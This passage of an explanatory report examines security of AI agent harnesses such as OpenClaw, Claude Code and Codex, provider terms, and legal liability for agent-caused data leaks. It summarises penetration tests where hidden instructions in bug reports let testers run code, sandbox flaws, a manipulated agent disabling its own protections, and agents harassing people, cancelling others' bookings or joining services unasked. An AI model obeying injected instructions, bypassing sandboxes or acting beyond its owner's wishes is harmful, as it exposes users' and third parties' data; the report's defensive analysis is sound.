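Company review does not always catch the kinds of mistakes that volunteers make. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The IBM researchers attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025, with permission, and compared what they learned with OpenClaw's design as of February 2026.

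One product helped developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. Outsiders with no access beyond posting bug reports could include instructions that the agent would read but a human reviewer would not see. The agent was limited to a list of permitted commands, but some of those could start other programs, which let the testers run code of their choice on the company's servers and reach copies of other customers' repositories. The development team had argued that a user who asked the agent to look at a bug report consented to everything the agent then did.

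The other product let customers build their own chatbots and run Python code. The testers again reached the underlying system, which had unrestricted access to the network. Data from earlier sessions was still in storage, so one customer might have been able to see another's files.

The permitted-command list failed for much the same reason as OpenClaw's. Both used a command's text to predict what it would do. Eykholt and colleagues found more layers of protection in OpenClaw than in either product, including approved senders, paired devices and optional containers. They also found that OpenClaw's rules applied at so many levels that operators could easily misunderstand them. With the sandbox off, a manipulated agent could change OpenClaw's own settings and disable protections.

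The paper shows that closed development and company reviews do not prevent these mistakes. It cannot show how common they are, because it covers only two products, neither of them Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI. The researchers also reviewed OpenClaw's design rather than attacking it as they did those two products.

### Published flaws in the labs' harnesses

Public records include several failures of permission and sandbox controls in the lab-built harnesses. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) and a database run by the security company Aikido each list a sandbox flaw in Codex. Rankiteo's *Anthropic*, a secondary report, describes two in Claude Code.

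| Flaw | What failed | Fixed | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, CVE-2025-59532 | The model could influence where the sandbox's limits lay | 0.39.0 | CVE, severity 8.6 |
| Codex CLI, protected folders | Commands could change the .git folder on some systems | 0.81.0 | In Aikido's database before any CVE |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-66479 | Network limits | 2.0.55 | CVE for the separate sandbox package |
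| Claude Code, second network flaw | Network limits | By 2.1.90 | No CVE |

These flaws broke boundaries that users had reason to trust. Other published flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI could let malicious projects steal keys or run hidden commands.

The records are too uneven to compare repair times fairly. The OSV and Aikido entries show which versions fixed the Codex flaws, but the time from first report to fix is unclear. In the Zero Day Initiative case, OpenAI took 41 days to confirm that it could reproduce the problem. OpenClaw quickly fixed the four Claw Chain flaws, in the same month that Cyera reported them, but one case is weak evidence about hundreds of other reports.

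Fixes also reach users in different ways. For CVE-2025-59532, OpenAI told people to update Codex through their package manager or reinstall it, according to a copy of the advisory on exploitDog. People who used Codex inside a code editor needed a separate update. OpenAI can change Codex's prompts from its own servers, but a sandbox fix has to be installed on the user's machine. Claude Code can update itself in the background, which protects people who never read advisories.

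Users still need advisories when their software updates automatically. Rankiteo reports that Anthropic fixed the first network flaw without announcing it, closed the report of the second as a duplicate, and listed neither on Claude Code's own advisory page. A user whose copy had updated itself would be safe from then on but might not know that an attacker could already have taken a key. Rankiteo recommends that people who used broad network allowlists check their logs and replace any exposed credentials, which they can do only if they hear about the flaw.

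### Why the counts cannot rank the products

OpenClaw has hundreds of published advisories, and the lab-built harnesses have far fewer. OpenClaw probably does have more vulnerabilities, because it grew very quickly and connects to more services. But much of the difference depends on who looked for vulnerabilities and how they counted them.

OpenClaw attracted an unusual number of researchers, some with powerful tools. *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* (Fort) describes how one company used an autonomous AI system to find 15 flaws within a couple of weeks. These accounted for about a fifth of the 73 advisories published by mid-February. A project without this scrutiny may have just as many flaws but no advisories.

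Access to source code also affects how easily researchers can find flaws. After Claude Code's source code leaked, the security firm Adversa found a flaw in its deny rules, according to SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*. In some cases, Claude Code asked the user about a command that a rule should have blocked. The leak made an existing flaw easier to find. Researchers have, by contrast, always been able to read OpenClaw's code.

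Vulnerability counts can differ even for the same product. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* (2026) reports more than 280 GitHub advisories for OpenClaw by March but only a little over 100 CVE numbers. The three command-rule flaws from February had the same underlying cause but count as three advisories. Anthropic pays a single bounty for several flaws with the same cause, and a company that also published them as a single advisory would appear to have a better record.

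A fair ranking would require the same team to spend the same effort on each harness, with equal access to the code and one definition of a flaw. Neither Eykholt and colleagues nor Barbaste and colleagues tried this. For now, operators can learn more from the causes of the flaws than from their number. If future OpenClaw advisories still describe permissions lost between steps, the maintainers will not have fixed the problem that both Suwansathit and colleagues and Trail of Bits found.

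## What the model providers' terms permit and require

Whichever harness operators choose, they need an account with a provider to run a commercial model, and must accept the provider's conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI set these out in three kinds of document. Usage policies limit what people may do with a model. Consumer and commercial terms define who is responsible for what the model does and how much the provider will pay if something goes wrong. Login rules determine which programs may use a subscription and which need an API key.

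The best-known dispute between a provider and a community harness, over the use of Claude subscriptions in OpenClaw, concerned only login rules and prices. Operators who paid for Claude with an API key could keep using it in OpenClaw.

### What an agent may do

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, applies to everyone who sends Claude a request, including people who reach it through somebody else's product. It covers an OpenClaw operator and a colleague who messages the operator's agent. People who build or deploy agents must make sure the agents' behavior complies, "including actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems". Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* describes most of the changes as clarifications, with new examples added because Claude now does longer and more independent work.

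Under this wording, an operator can break the rules without asking for anything improper. Andrew's agent, which ran on an Anthropic model, reportedly cancelled another person's gym reservation. The current policy bans unauthorised access to other people's systems and bypassing the guardrails or terms of other services, so a similar cancellation today could well break it. The policy also bans harassing or humiliating people. The operator of MJ Rathbun denied ordering the attack on Shambaugh, but that denial would not excuse an operator whose agent did the same with Claude.

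The rules are less clear for an agent that answers email in its owner's name. Anthropic bans using Claude to convince people that they are dealing with a human, and it requires consumer-facing agents to disclose that they are AI. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users, forbid presenting the model's output as human work. A private assistant is not obviously "consumer-facing", but people who receive its replies may think the owner wrote them. An operator can avoid the problem by having the agent say that it is an AI.

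The two companies differ more on decisions about people. Suppose a landlord has an agent rank rental applications. Under Anthropic's policy, a qualified person must review the ranking before anyone acts on it, and the applicants must be told that AI was involved. OpenAI's terms for individuals prohibit the task, because they don't allow output about a person to be used for housing, credit, employment or similar decisions.

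Anthropic's most detailed technical rules apply when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone and nobody approves each command. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it. If the equipment loses its connection to Anthropic, it must stop or stay in a safe state. The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model, must enforce limits on speed, force or temperature. Household devices are exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and the worst they could cause is discomfort or inconvenience.

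A sandbox applies the same principle to software, but Anthropic's policy does not require a sandbox, approval prompts or a list of permitted senders for an agent that handles mail and files. Leaving OpenClaw's sandbox off does not in itself break the policy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are similarly general. They require users of OpenAI's own agents, which it calls "dots", to provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This includes clear instructions, suitable limits and a review of what the agent does, but OpenAI leaves the method to the user.

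Anthropic's rules are unclear for operators who want to test their own protections. They allow security testing on systems that the tester owns, but separately ban using jailbreaks or prompt injection to bypass the safeguards in Anthropic's products without its permission. An operator who sends their own agent a hostile test email may be testing the harness, Anthropic's model or both.

### Responsibility under the contracts

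Individual subscriptions and API keys come under different contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individual Claude subscriptions, while its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover API keys. OpenAI's Terms of Use cover individuals, and its Services Agreement covers API customers. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents, gives January 1, 2026 as the Services Agreement's effective date. OpenAI's *Business Terms* are an older version of that agreement, and the table marks the entries that come from them.

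| | Anthropic subscription | Anthropic API | OpenAI subscription | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms effective | October 8, 2025 | June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |
| Agents' actions | User is responsible for "all Actions" | User is responsible under the Usage Policy of November 12, 2026 | User is "responsible for actions they take" (OpenAI's own agents, Service terms of November 13, 2026) | Same clause for OpenAI's own agents |
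| Outputs | User should not rely on them "without independently confirming their accuracy" | "Customer's responsibility to evaluate" whether they suit the task | User "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" | Older terms: customer is "solely responsible for all use" |
| Keys and logins | User may not share them "with anyone else" | Customer must "promptly notify" Anthropic of a compromised account | User may not share "account credentials" | Older terms: customer may not "buy, sell, or transfer API keys" |
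| Indemnity from the customer | For claims arising from the user's use | For claims about the customer's data or prohibited use | From businesses only | Older terms: for prohibited use, the customer's application or its inputs |
| Indemnity from the provider | None | Intellectual property claims only | None | Intellectual property claims only |
| Limit on damages | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Fees for the previous 12 months | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Payments for the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas |

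The OpenAI subscription column does not apply to individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, because OpenAI has separate terms for them.

All these contracts make account holders responsible for their accounts. For API customers, this matters most when someone steals a key. Anthropic holds customers responsible for activity under their accounts and for the fees those accounts incur. If malware copies a key from OpenClaw's data folder and a thief uses it, the operator may initially be liable for the charges and must promptly tell Anthropic.

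It is unclear whether customers of hosted versions of OpenClaw may give the host their API key. Anthropic's consumer terms ban sharing API keys. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, a page of Claude Code's documentation, is more specific and lets customers place their own keys in a secrets manager or a machine image for their own authorised users, provided that Anthropic bills the key's owner and nobody resells the access. Developers may not collect or store Claude login tokens. A host that runs a separate machine for each customer may therefore have a reasonable case for holding the customer's API key, but not their Claude login.

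Hobbyists who switch from a subscription to an API key accept a different kind of contract. Anthropic's commercial terms apply to every use of an Anthropic API key, but they include the sentence "Services under these Terms are not for consumer use." A person who follows Anthropic's rule and uses an API key to run a family assistant on OpenClaw therefore has to accept terms written for businesses.

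Users keep this responsibility when they choose a lab-built harness. The same consumer or commercial terms apply to Claude Code, depending on the account. If Claude Code deletes the wrong folder, its user is as responsible under the contract as an OpenClaw operator would be, even though Anthropic had far more control over what happened because it made both the model and the harness.

### Indemnities and limits on damages

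An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Suppose an agent emails a client's confidential contract to the wrong person, and the client makes a claim against both the operator and Anthropic. If the operator used an individual subscription, Anthropic's terms would require the operator to cover Anthropic's losses. An API customer has a narrower duty, limited to claims about prohibited use or about data the customer supplied, which probably included the contract because the model had to read it. OpenAI asks for an indemnity from businesses but not from individual subscribers.

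Neither provider indemnifies the operator for a leak like this. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend API customers only against claims of intellectual property infringement, such as copyright claims. That promise is weaker for people who use a community harness. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining Claude with technology that Anthropic did not provide. OpenAI's exclusion seems broader, because its indemnity for outputs does not apply if someone used the output with other companies' products. That arguably covers all output that passes through OpenClaw or OpenCode.

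The terms limit customers to recovering small amounts. Someone who has paid $200 a month for a Claude subscription could recover at most $1,200 from Anthropic, and someone on the $20 ChatGPT plan at most $240 from OpenAI. Anthropic's commercial terms also exclude lost data, lost profits and other indirect losses, which are likely to make up most of the damage when an agent goes wrong.

The liability cap in Anthropic's commercial terms protects both sides but does not apply to indemnities. An API customer who spent $300 in a year could therefore recover at most $300 from Anthropic for an ordinary claim, but could owe Anthropic an uncapped amount under the indemnity. All these limits apply only as far as the law allows, and liability law determines whether they affect the client whose contract leaked.

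### How subscriptions for OpenClaw ended

A subscription costs the same each month, up to a usage limit, while an API customer pays for every token. Early OpenClaw users could connect a Claude subscription through OAuth, a login method that gives a program a token instead of the user's password. Anthropic closed this route in stages:

1. On January 9, 2026, Anthropic introduced technical blocks against programs that pretended to be Claude Code, according to the unofficial site AI Hackers.
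2. In mid-February, Anthropic published clearer rules against using consumer login tokens in third-party agents. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* dates them to February 18.
3. On April 4, Anthropic stopped letting Pro and Max subscribers use their plans' included usage in OpenClaw. It said other third-party harnesses would follow within weeks.

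Anthropic probably made the February change in Claude Code's documentation, not in the Consumer Terms as some reports say, because those terms still had their October 2025 date in July 2026. The terms already banned automated access without an API key unless Anthropic explicitly allowed it, so the February wording seems to have explained how an older rule applied to agents.

The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that after April 4, subscribers could buy "extra usage" on top of their plan or switch to an API key. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and offered discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance. Some users expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much as before. Steinberger and Dave Morin, an investor, tried to negotiate, but by their account won only a week's delay.

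Google narrowed its consumers' choices in June by ending Gemini CLI service for them.

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, lets customers use their subscriptions in third-party agents. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) noted in February that ChatGPT subscriptions still worked in them. Tibo Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, later confirmed that this was allowed, according to the software vendor Manifest. Sottiaux said Pi and OpenCode already made up 10% of Codex traffic. Manifest also reports an OpenAI estimate that a $20 plan buys about $100 to $200 worth of tokens. OpenAI was therefore providing much the same kind of subsidy that Anthropic had ended. It had its own reasons to do so, because it sponsored OpenClaw and employed Steinberger.

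OpenAI has since built a more formal arrangement, described in *Sign in with ChatGPT*. Some partner tools can ask to draw on the usage included in a customer's plan. The customer approves this separately from the login and can limit how much the tool uses. The tool does not get the customer's ChatGPT conversations or memory. This is safer than handing over a general login token, but none of the six initial partners OpenAI names makes a community harness. They are business software companies such as Notion and GitLab.

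Users of other harnesses therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's informal permission. The company's Terms of Use still ban extracting output "automatically or programmatically", which a strict reader could apply to any harness. OpenAI could also narrow its permission, much as Anthropic did.

Anthropic's rules have become more explicit. The current Usage Policy bans services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent the product or client being used". As of October 2026, Anthropic also told developers in its documentation to use API keys and forbade them to offer a Claude login in their own products. The documentation did not mention the extra-usage option from April, so an API key is the clearer choice for a community harness.

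Products that run Claude Code itself may still let users sign in with their own subscriptions if the products' developers accept the commercial terms, leave Claude Code unmodified and do not resell the usage. OpenClaw can run Claude Code, so it might qualify. But Anthropic's advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", and the documentation does not specify whether an agent that runs day and night meets that description.

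### Capacity, competition and safety

Anthropic gave load and cost as its reasons. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not designed subscriptions for the way third-party tools use them, and that it was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. The Next Web estimates that one OpenClaw agent could make API calls costing $1,000 to $5,000 in a day, while the Max plan costs $200 a month.

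That estimate probably describes an extreme case. The same article puts a typical task at $0.50 to $2.00, so an agent would have to complete between 500 and 10,000 tasks a day to reach those totals. The article also cites more than 135,000 running OpenClaw instances as a measure of the problem, but that is SecurityScorecard's count of instances exposed to the internet, which does not show how many used Claude subscriptions. Still, even much lighter use could cost more than a fixed monthly fee brings in.

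Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open source. Anthropic kept Claude Code in the subscription plans while restricting rival programs, which gave subscribers a reason to prefer Claude Code. If total load had been the only concern, Anthropic could have lowered the usage limit for every program. Steinberger, by then at OpenAI, had his own interest in the dispute. The capacity problem and the commercial advantage were probably both real.

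The cut-off was not a safety measure. Anthropic did not justify it as one, and an operator who switched to an API key could run the same model in the same harness, with the same permissions and no sandbox. The rule against storing other people's Claude tokens does improve security, because a stolen token can give an attacker access to an account, but it does not protect the agent's other secrets.

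The change in price could still affect safety indirectly. Operators who pay by the token have more reason to notice a runaway agent. The Reddit user whose agent used two million tokens overnight would have paid between $6 and $30 at the April prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the mix of input and output. But higher prices may also push operators towards cheaper models. In Shan and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw's resistance to attack depended heavily on the model, so switching to a cheaper one could make an agent easier to manipulate.

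### What providers can see and do

A provider sees every prompt the harness sends and every tool call the model returns. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use for violations of the Usage Policy and can warn customers, slow their access, suspend them or close their accounts. Other safeguards block some outputs as the model produces them, though Anthropic notes that a block does not necessarily mean the user broke a rule. The company also reports detected child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

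API customers get somewhat firmer promises about suspension than subscribers do. Anthropic's commercial terms list the grounds for suspending a customer, including prohibited use and risk to the service. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but it accepts no liability for losses in the meantime. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic can suspend access at any time without notice. OpenAI can suspend individual users who break its rules or whose use could cause harm, and it lets them appeal.

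Suspension can stop a harmful agent, but it can also interrupt useful work. If an OpenClaw operator relies on a single provider, the agent would stop working on every messaging service at once, and an unattended job might fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic may suspend an API customer when any of that customer's users breaks the rules, so one person's conduct on a shared gateway can affect everyone who uses it. This gives the operator another reason to restrict who can message the agent.

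Providers cannot directly see most of the protections on the operator's machine. If OpenClaw runs a shell command, the provider may see the command and its output, but not whether the harness asked a person first or used a sandbox. It also cannot inspect the list of permitted senders, the file where the operator keeps passwords, or old transcripts on disk. Some of this information may appear in a prompt, but the provider cannot verify it. Some programs have even falsely identified themselves as Claude Code.

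A single provider may not see the whole task. MJ Rathbun's operator used models from more than one company, and each company could have received requests that looked harmless on their own. Scripts that an agent leaves running can act without further model calls, so suspending the account does not necessarily stop them.

### Data retention and training

The choice between a subscription and an API key also affects what the provider may do with users' data. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic may train models on users' conversations and their results unless the users opt out. Even if they opt out, it may use material that they submit with feedback or that its systems flag for safety review. When Anthropic (2025) introduced the current choice about training, which covers coding sessions as well as chats, it extended data retention to five years for users who allow training.

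Anthropic's commercial terms do not let it train models on API customers' content. An operator who had allowed training on a subscription and moved OpenClaw to an API key in April therefore paid more but got better data protection. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) describes new details about multi-step tasks and connected apps, but those changes, in force since July 8, apply only to consumer accounts.

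OpenAI also treats individual subscribers and API customers differently. It may use individual subscribers' content to improve its services, though they can opt out of training. In its older Business Terms, OpenAI promised not to use API customers' content to develop or improve its services.

A provider that is barred from training on customers' content may still keep it. Anthropic needs some access to requests to monitor for abuse, and it offers zero data retention only to some organisations. API customers can ask it to destroy their content, but it may keep what the law requires and copies in automated backups. Deleting OpenClaw's transcript does not remove the provider's copy of a password sent in a prompt.

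Much of what an agent sends belongs to other people. Both companies require users to promise that they have the rights and permissions needed to submit their inputs. When an OpenClaw agent reads a mailbox, the operator makes that promise about every email in it. If the operator uses a consumer subscription with training switched on, the provider may use those messages to train its models.

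## Who answers for a data leak

A provider's contract allocates responsibility only between the provider and its customer. The people whose records an agent leaks usually have no contract with the provider or the harness's maintainers, so their rights come from general law, mainly data protection, cybersecurity and liability rules.

Suppose a Dutch accountancy firm with four employees runs OpenClaw on an office computer, using a commercial model through an API key. The agent emails a stranger a spreadsheet with the names, addresses and bank details of 600 customers. The cause might be a gateway left open to the internet, a malicious skill, a bug in OpenClaw, a careless hosting company, or a model that followed an instruction hidden in an email. Who has to answer for the leak may depend on the cause, even though the customers' loss is the same in each case.

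### The firm's duties under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The firm is the controller because it collected the records and chose to let an agent read them. It stays the controller even if no employee chose the email's recipient.

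A controller must protect the data with security suited to the risk. It must report a leak to the national regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, as it may well be with bank details. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk leaks. Fines for inadequate security or failing to notify can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the limits double for breaches of the regulation's basic principles.

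Customers can also claim compensation. In December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the controller has to prove its security was adequate, although a breach alone does not prove that it was inadequate. The court also ruled that a person's well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. An accountancy firm that had kept OpenClaw's defaults would find it hard to prove that its security was adequate, because it would have to explain why a program that reads strangers' emails could send out customer files with no approval prompt and no sandbox.

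OpenClaw's maintainers are neither controllers nor processors in this case, because their software runs on the firm's computer and they never receive the records. The GDPR's introductory text encourages software makers to take data protection into account, but the binding duties fall on those who use the software. The firm therefore answers to the regulator for keeping the default settings that the maintainers chose.

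A company that hosts OpenClaw for the firm would normally be a processor. It needs a written contract with the firm, has its own duty to keep the data secure, and must report a breach to the firm without undue delay. A model provider is usually a processor too if it uses the records only on the firm's instructions. If it trains its own models on them, it becomes a controller for that use because it decides the purpose. A firm that ran its agent on a consumer subscription could be breaking the GDPR before anything leaked, because it would probably lack the contract it needs with a processor.

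The GDPR does not apply to individuals who use data for "a purely personal or household activity", such as sorting family photos or private email. The Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly and has refused it to a Swedish woman who wrote about her colleagues on a public web page and to a Czech man whose home security camera filmed the street. Someone who uses one agent for both a family calendar and freelance clients has no exemption for the clients' data. The exemption covers only the individual, so a host or provider working for that person still has to comply.

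### What the MIT licence disclaims

OpenClaw's MIT licence provides the software without any warranty and rules out liability for the software's authors. A firm that downloaded the program for free and lost money because of an ordinary bug would probably recover nothing from the maintainers.

The disclaimer may not protect the maintainers from claims by the firm's customers, who never accepted the licence, although those customers would still need a legal ground for a claim. Many countries also refuse to enforce disclaimers of liability for deliberate harm. German law does not let people exclude it in advance, and California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. A maintainer who knowingly hid a backdoor in a release could not rely on the disclaimer in either place.

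The licence also covers only the software. A company that charges for hosting OpenClaw makes its own promises about the service, and if it leaves a customer's backups open to the public, the MIT licence does not excuse it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers open-source software only when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity" (EUR-Lex). Charging for the software counts as commercial activity, and giving it away to earn money from another service can also count.

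The table applies the Act to harnesses. It also draws on Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises non-binding guidance that the European Commission adopted on July 27, 2026.

| Who supplies the harness | Role | Duty to report | Other duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that sells it, or uses it to earn money from other services | Manufacturer | Since September 11, 2026 | Secure design, security updates and more, from December 11, 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
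| A foundation that gives it away and supports it long term for commercial use | Open-source steward | From December 11, 2027 | Security policy and cooperation with authorities, from December 11, 2027 | None |
| An individual who gives it away | None | None | None | None |
| A company that only runs it remotely for customers | Usually outside the Act | None | Other cybersecurity law may apply | None under this Act |

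The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward because it employs staff to maintain the software, and companies such as NVIDIA build products on it. Under the Act, financial support from manufacturers such as OpenAI does not in itself make OpenClaw commercial. A non-profit's open-source work also stays non-commercial if the organisation spends all its earnings after costs on its non-profit aims.

According to Orrick, the guidance places responsibility for open-source software on whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. The foundation publishes OpenClaw, but Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. An authority would probably hold the foundation responsible, since Steinberger acts on its behalf. If it treated Steinberger as the publisher instead, nobody would have a steward's duties, because the Act does not cover individuals who give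 software away.

Volunteers who contribute code to OpenClaw without controlling its releases have no duties under the Act. Hosting free software does not by itself make a site a distributor, and this rule probably covers most of what ClawHub does.

A steward's duties are light. The *Stewards Playbook* from OpenSSF, an open-source security organisation, summarises them as a public security policy, a contact point for reports of flaws, cooperation with authorities, and reporting in certain cases. The foundation already publishes a security policy and accepts private reports, so it may not have to change much. An authority can order a steward to correct a failure but, as the European Commission confirms, cannot fine it.

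Since September, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. In both cases, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Manufacturers must tell affected users too. In the accountancy case, the "user" is the firm, and only the GDPR requires anyone to tell the 600 customers.

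ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU agency that runs the reporting platform, gives December 11, 2027 as the date this duty starts for stewards. The foundation therefore has no duty under the Act to report an attack on OpenClaw today, though it can do so voluntarily. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is less precise and makes the duty seem broader by stating that "all entities" must now report.

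Anthropic and OpenAI are probably manufacturers under the Act, because Claude Code and Codex CLI run on customers' machines and come with paid subscriptions or paid model access. This applies even though Codex is open source. The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before it began. If an attacker exploited the same kind of flaw in Codex and OpenClaw, the Act could therefore require a report from OpenAI but not from the OpenClaw Foundation.

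From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to supply products with "a secure by default configuration" if their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. Anthropic might then have to justify leaving Claude Code's sandbox off. A product already on the market by that date is exempt from most of the requirements until someone substantially modifies it, but harnesses change so quickly that the exemption may be short. The OpenClaw Foundation, as a steward, would have no duty to supply secure defaults, although OpenClaw's defaults are looser than Claude Code's. A company that sold its own modified version of OpenClaw would have a manufacturer's duties for the parts it had changed, or for the whole product if the changes affected its overall security.

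### The new Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act does not itself give leak victims compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and products already on the market stay under the older rules. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier by changing the cutoff in the text from after December 9 to after December 8.

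The directive treats software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it online, according to a copy of its introductory text on Lexaris. It treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. But it excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the free version of OpenClaw is probably exempt. A supplier can lose the exemption without charging money. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial. A company that builds free software into a product it sells can be liable for defects in that software.

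It is harder to say whether the directive covers skills, because information is not a product under the directive and many skills contain only text. A court would have to decide whether plain English that controls an agent is software or information.

Even for commercial software, the directive gives the firm's customers little protection. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work. Under its introductory text, a privacy infringement or a purely financial loss does not by itself create liability. If a defective commercial agent erased someone's family photos, that person might have a claim under the directive, but if it sent the photos to a stranger, they would have to claim under the GDPR or national law. The firm cannot claim for its own losses either, because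 the directive compensates only natural persons.

### The same leak in California

If the firm were in California, its customers could sue for negligence. They would have to show that the firm owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused them harm. The firm knew that the records were sensitive and chose what the agent could reach, so the first two points may not be hard to prove. Harm is often harder to establish. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, people who sue for damages in federal court cannot rely on the risk of future misuse alone. Customers in the EU can establish harm more easily, because a well-founded fear of misuse may be enough.

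A negligence claim against the maintainers would be weaker. The customers would have to persuade a court that people who give software away owe a duty of care to strangers whose data someone else puts into it. The maintainers could reply that the firm had ignored their published security advice.

Every US state requires businesses to notify people about certain breaches. Since January 2026, businesses in California have generally had 30 days from discovering a breach to tell the residents affected. A company that only stores the data for someone else must tell the data's owner immediately. But California's law covers fewer kinds of information than the GDPR, mainly names combined with details such as Social Security numbers, medical information, or account numbers with the codes needed to use them. If the spreadsheet contained only names and addresses, this law would not require any notification,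 but the Dutch firm would still have to assess the risk and probably report the leak.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the accountancy firm nor the model's provider could escape liability by saying that the agent had decided by itself to send the email.

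AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The firm could blame the provider, and the provider could blame the firm's settings. The law may be less clear for maintainers, because OpenClaw has no model of its own and a court would have to decide whether a harness counts as artificial intelligence.

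### Five causes of one leak

In the Netherlands, the firm has to assess the leak and usually report it, whatever the cause. The table shows who might have to compensate the customers. It leaves out any attacker, who would be liable in every case. "Unclear" means a claim under national law is possible but uncertain.

| Cause | The firm | OpenClaw's maintainers | Skill author | Hosting company | Model provider |
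|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway left open | Probably | Unlikely | No | Only if it set up the gateway | Unlikely |
| Malicious skill | Depends on its precautions | Unclear, if they knew about the skill | Yes | Only if it installed the skill | Unlikely |
| Bug in OpenClaw | Depends on its precautions | Unclear | No | If it failed to install a fix | Unlikely |
| Careless host | Possibly, with a claim against the host | Unlikely | No | Yes | Unlikely |
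| Injected instruction | Probably | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Unclear |

The firm has the least defence if it left the gateway open, against the advice in OpenClaw's documentation. The danger was also public knowledge. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs that found hundreds of exposed control panels leaking complete configuration files, including API keys. A regulator could reasonably expect a firm that handles bank details to have checked whether its gateway was exposed.

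The easiest party to blame is the person who wrote the malicious skill, who is often also the hardest to find. That person commits a crime and becomes a controller under the GDPR by stealing the records and deciding what to do with them. But after a campaign like ClawHavoc, the firm's customers may know only the name of a deleted account.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some protection to the foundation that operates ClawHub. A hosting service is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it loses this protection if it learns of the content and does not act quickly. The foundation would be in a worse position if a researcher had reported the skill weeks before the firm installed it. The firm could help its own case by showing that it chose a skill with a "Pass" and limited what the agent could reach, though the "Pass" alone would be weak evidence of care.

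If the cause was a bug in OpenClaw, the timing of the firm's updates matters most. A firm that installed fixes promptly and was attacked through an unknown flaw has a good argument that its security was adequate, but one that ignored an available fix for two months does not. Operators can also be harmed by mistakes elsewhere in the software supply chain. Zheng and colleagues describe how an attacker stole a maintainer's publishing credentials for Axios, a code library, and released a malicious version that affected some OpenClaw installations. Neither the operators nor OpenClaw's maintainers had written the harmful code. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers, but not stewards, to take care over the components they build in.

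A hosting company that neglects its own security duties can owe compensation directly. Under the GDPR, if the firm and the host are both responsible for the damage, a customer can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. The firm might therefore have to pay first and then pursue a bankrupt host. NIS 2, a separate EU cybersecurity directive, also requires medium-sized and larger cloud companies to manage security risks. The firm would have no such contract with a service like Moltbook that its agent had joined without being asked, but it might still have to explain why the agent could share data there.

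Responsibility for a leak is hardest to assign when an injected instruction caused it, because every program may have worked as designed. OpenClaw's security policy and the provider's terms both leave the firm responsible.

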